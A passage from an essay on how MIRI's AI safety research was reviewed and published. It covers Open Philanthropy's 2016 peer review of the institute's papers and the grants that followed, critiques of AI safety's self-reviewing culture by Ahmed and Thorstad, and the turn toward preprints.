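This is a good reason to stop counting silence against the reports, but it isn't evidence that they are correct, and it gives only limited support to self-publishing. Karnofsky thought Bostrom's message was very similar to the institute's but "more clearly and carefully stated", and he noticed that many of Bostrom's points were new to people working in AI. Yudkowsky had been making some of those points online for more than ten years, but they were widely discussed only after Bostrom, an Oxford professor, made them in a book from a university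 press.

### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether the institute's current research was any good. Few people outside the institute had the background to judge it, so Open Philanthropy organised its own version of peer review before deciding on a grant. The institute submitted five papers or results from 2015 and 2016, which it chose partly to show what newer staff could do. None of Yudkowsky's four reports was reviewed. Four of the submissions were about logical uncertainty, the problem for which Yudkowsky in 2010 could only suggest asking a human mathematician. The fifth was about how a program can reason about programs like itself.

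The process was more thorough than at most journals:

1. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers examined each of the four papers that existed in writing. The advisers included Christiano and Amodei.
2. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Three of the papers had two outside reviews each, and the fourth had one, because so few people were qualified.
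3. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and its relevance to safe AI.
4. The advisers and staff met for a day to compare their impressions.

The fifth result, on "logical induction", had no outside review because the institute wanted to keep it confidential. Some of the people involved weren't entirely independent. Dewey had written one of the institute's few refereed papers and designed its document template, and Christiano had collaborated with its researchers.

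On the whole, reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. They generally didn't believe solving the institute's research problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That outcome looks much more likely now than it did in 2016.

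One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did impress its reviewer, who thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. It was also the only one of the five already published in refereed conference proceedings. This is only one case, but it fits the claim that outside review selects for better work, or at least for work that outsiders can recognise as good.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 for one year, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but most of the criticisms reasonable. The institute was more confident than the reviewers about two of the papers because they had led directly to logical induction, which it considered a more important result. It conceded that its explanations might have been weak.

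The institute had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, even if it had made real progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion with its researchers. If that is right, the negative reviews are weak evidence of the research's quality, but the institute also had no quick way to convince competent strangers. That is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to trust it.

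A year later Open Philanthropy (2017) awarded the institute $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. One reason for the increase was a very favourable review of logical induction by a respected machine-learning researcher. By then the institute had written up the result, so an outsider could examine it. Open Philanthropy's staff were still sceptical about the research as a whole, but they took more seriously the chance that it would prove extremely valuable.

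In 2016, Open Philanthropy credited the institute with writing publicly and in depth about AI values "as early as 2001", when very few others were doing so. This must refer mainly to *Creating Friendly AI*. Advisers and staff generally agreed that the institute deserved some money in recognition, but they also believed that its odd and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid to be associated with it.

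### A community that reviews itself

Later critics looked at the whole field that had grown up around these ideas. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied what they call the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning how its members produce knowledge and come to accept it. They examined online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these both produce knowledge and build the community. A forum post, for example, can present a research result and also draw in a reader who may later judge other people's results.

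Ahmed's group concludes that one has to understand this culture to evaluate its claims. That seems right but incomplete. If most people who approve of an argument entered the field because they found it convincing, their approval is weaker evidence than it looks. The readers of SL4 in 2001 were an early example. But studying how people came to believe something can't show whether it is true, so one still has to check the argument.

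The study appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. According to Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the issue's editors also criticize ordinary computer science publishing, arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say there. If they are right, reviewers at a mainstream computer science venue would also have judged the institute's reports with bias, though of a different kind.

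In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't overcome the reasons for doubt. He also objects that people concerned about AI risk rely heavily on blog posts and in-house reports. Comments on a blog post usually come after publication, from whoever happens to be interested, and nobody can require the author to change anything.

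Some evidence suggests that referees do better. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed papers submitted to four leading economics journals and found that those with stronger referee recommendations later received more citations. But citations partly measure how well a paper fits its field, and the institute's reports didn't fit very well into any field.

Thorstad wrote in a forum comment that the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* had rejected his paper criticising some mathematical arguments that AI systems will seek power. The editor thought the arguments were so poor that printing even a "critical takedown" of them might lend them legitimacy. Thorstad said this is the most common reason leading journals reject his criticisms of effective altruism, the movement that provides much of AI safety's funding.

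Journals can therefore keep out the refutation of an unrefereed argument as well as the argument itself. This supports part of what Karnofsky concluded in 2016, since an outsider who finds no criticism in the journals can't tell whether academics have answered an argument or refused to discuss it. In this case the editor had a very unfavourable opinion, but readers of the journal wouldn't have learned the reasons for it.

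Thorstad also said that Open Philanthropy had commissioned academic reviews of some of its own best-known reports and hadn't always acted on the unenthusiastic ones. Reviews matter more when the recipient has a decision to make, as in 2016, when the reviews of the institute's papers helped determine the size of a grant.

### Preprints and speed

Yudkowsky's ideas reached Chalmers, Bostrom and a doctoral student at Rutgers without going through a journal, which defenders of self-publishing can cite in its favor. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that many of today's leading AI safety researchers say his writings influenced their decision to enter the field. This shows that serious people read him, but it is weaker evidence on whether they found his mistakes, and those who found the reports unconvincing had little reason to write about them.

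The rest of machine learning has also moved towards his way of publishing. Researchers of all kinds now post preprints, and big papers have often spread on social media before a conference presents them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and he compared three months at the forefront of AI to three years elsewhere. Some overworked academics also have ChatGPT do their reviewing, a practice that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned.

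Transformer also reports that researchers who study language complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore mainstream venues and therefore reinvent existing methods. A referee might have made a similar complaint about *Creating Friendly AI*. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Yudkowsky had given Muehlhauser the last of these reasons in 2011.

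The comparison with preprints is a weaker defense of the institute's old reports than it seems. An experiment on a current AI model may be out of date within months, so researchers have good reason to publish it quickly. Yudkowsky was writing about what humanity would want and how an agent should choose, and he could have waited a year for referees. Machine-learning researchers can also often rerun one another's experiments, but finding a mistake in an argument about extrapolated volition takes careful thought by critics who know the earlier literature.

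The institute now publishes both preprints and in-house reports. MIRI lists four articles for 2025, mostly on how governments could stop or control dangerous AI development. Three are preprints in a public archive, and the fourth is an in-house report numbered 2025-1.
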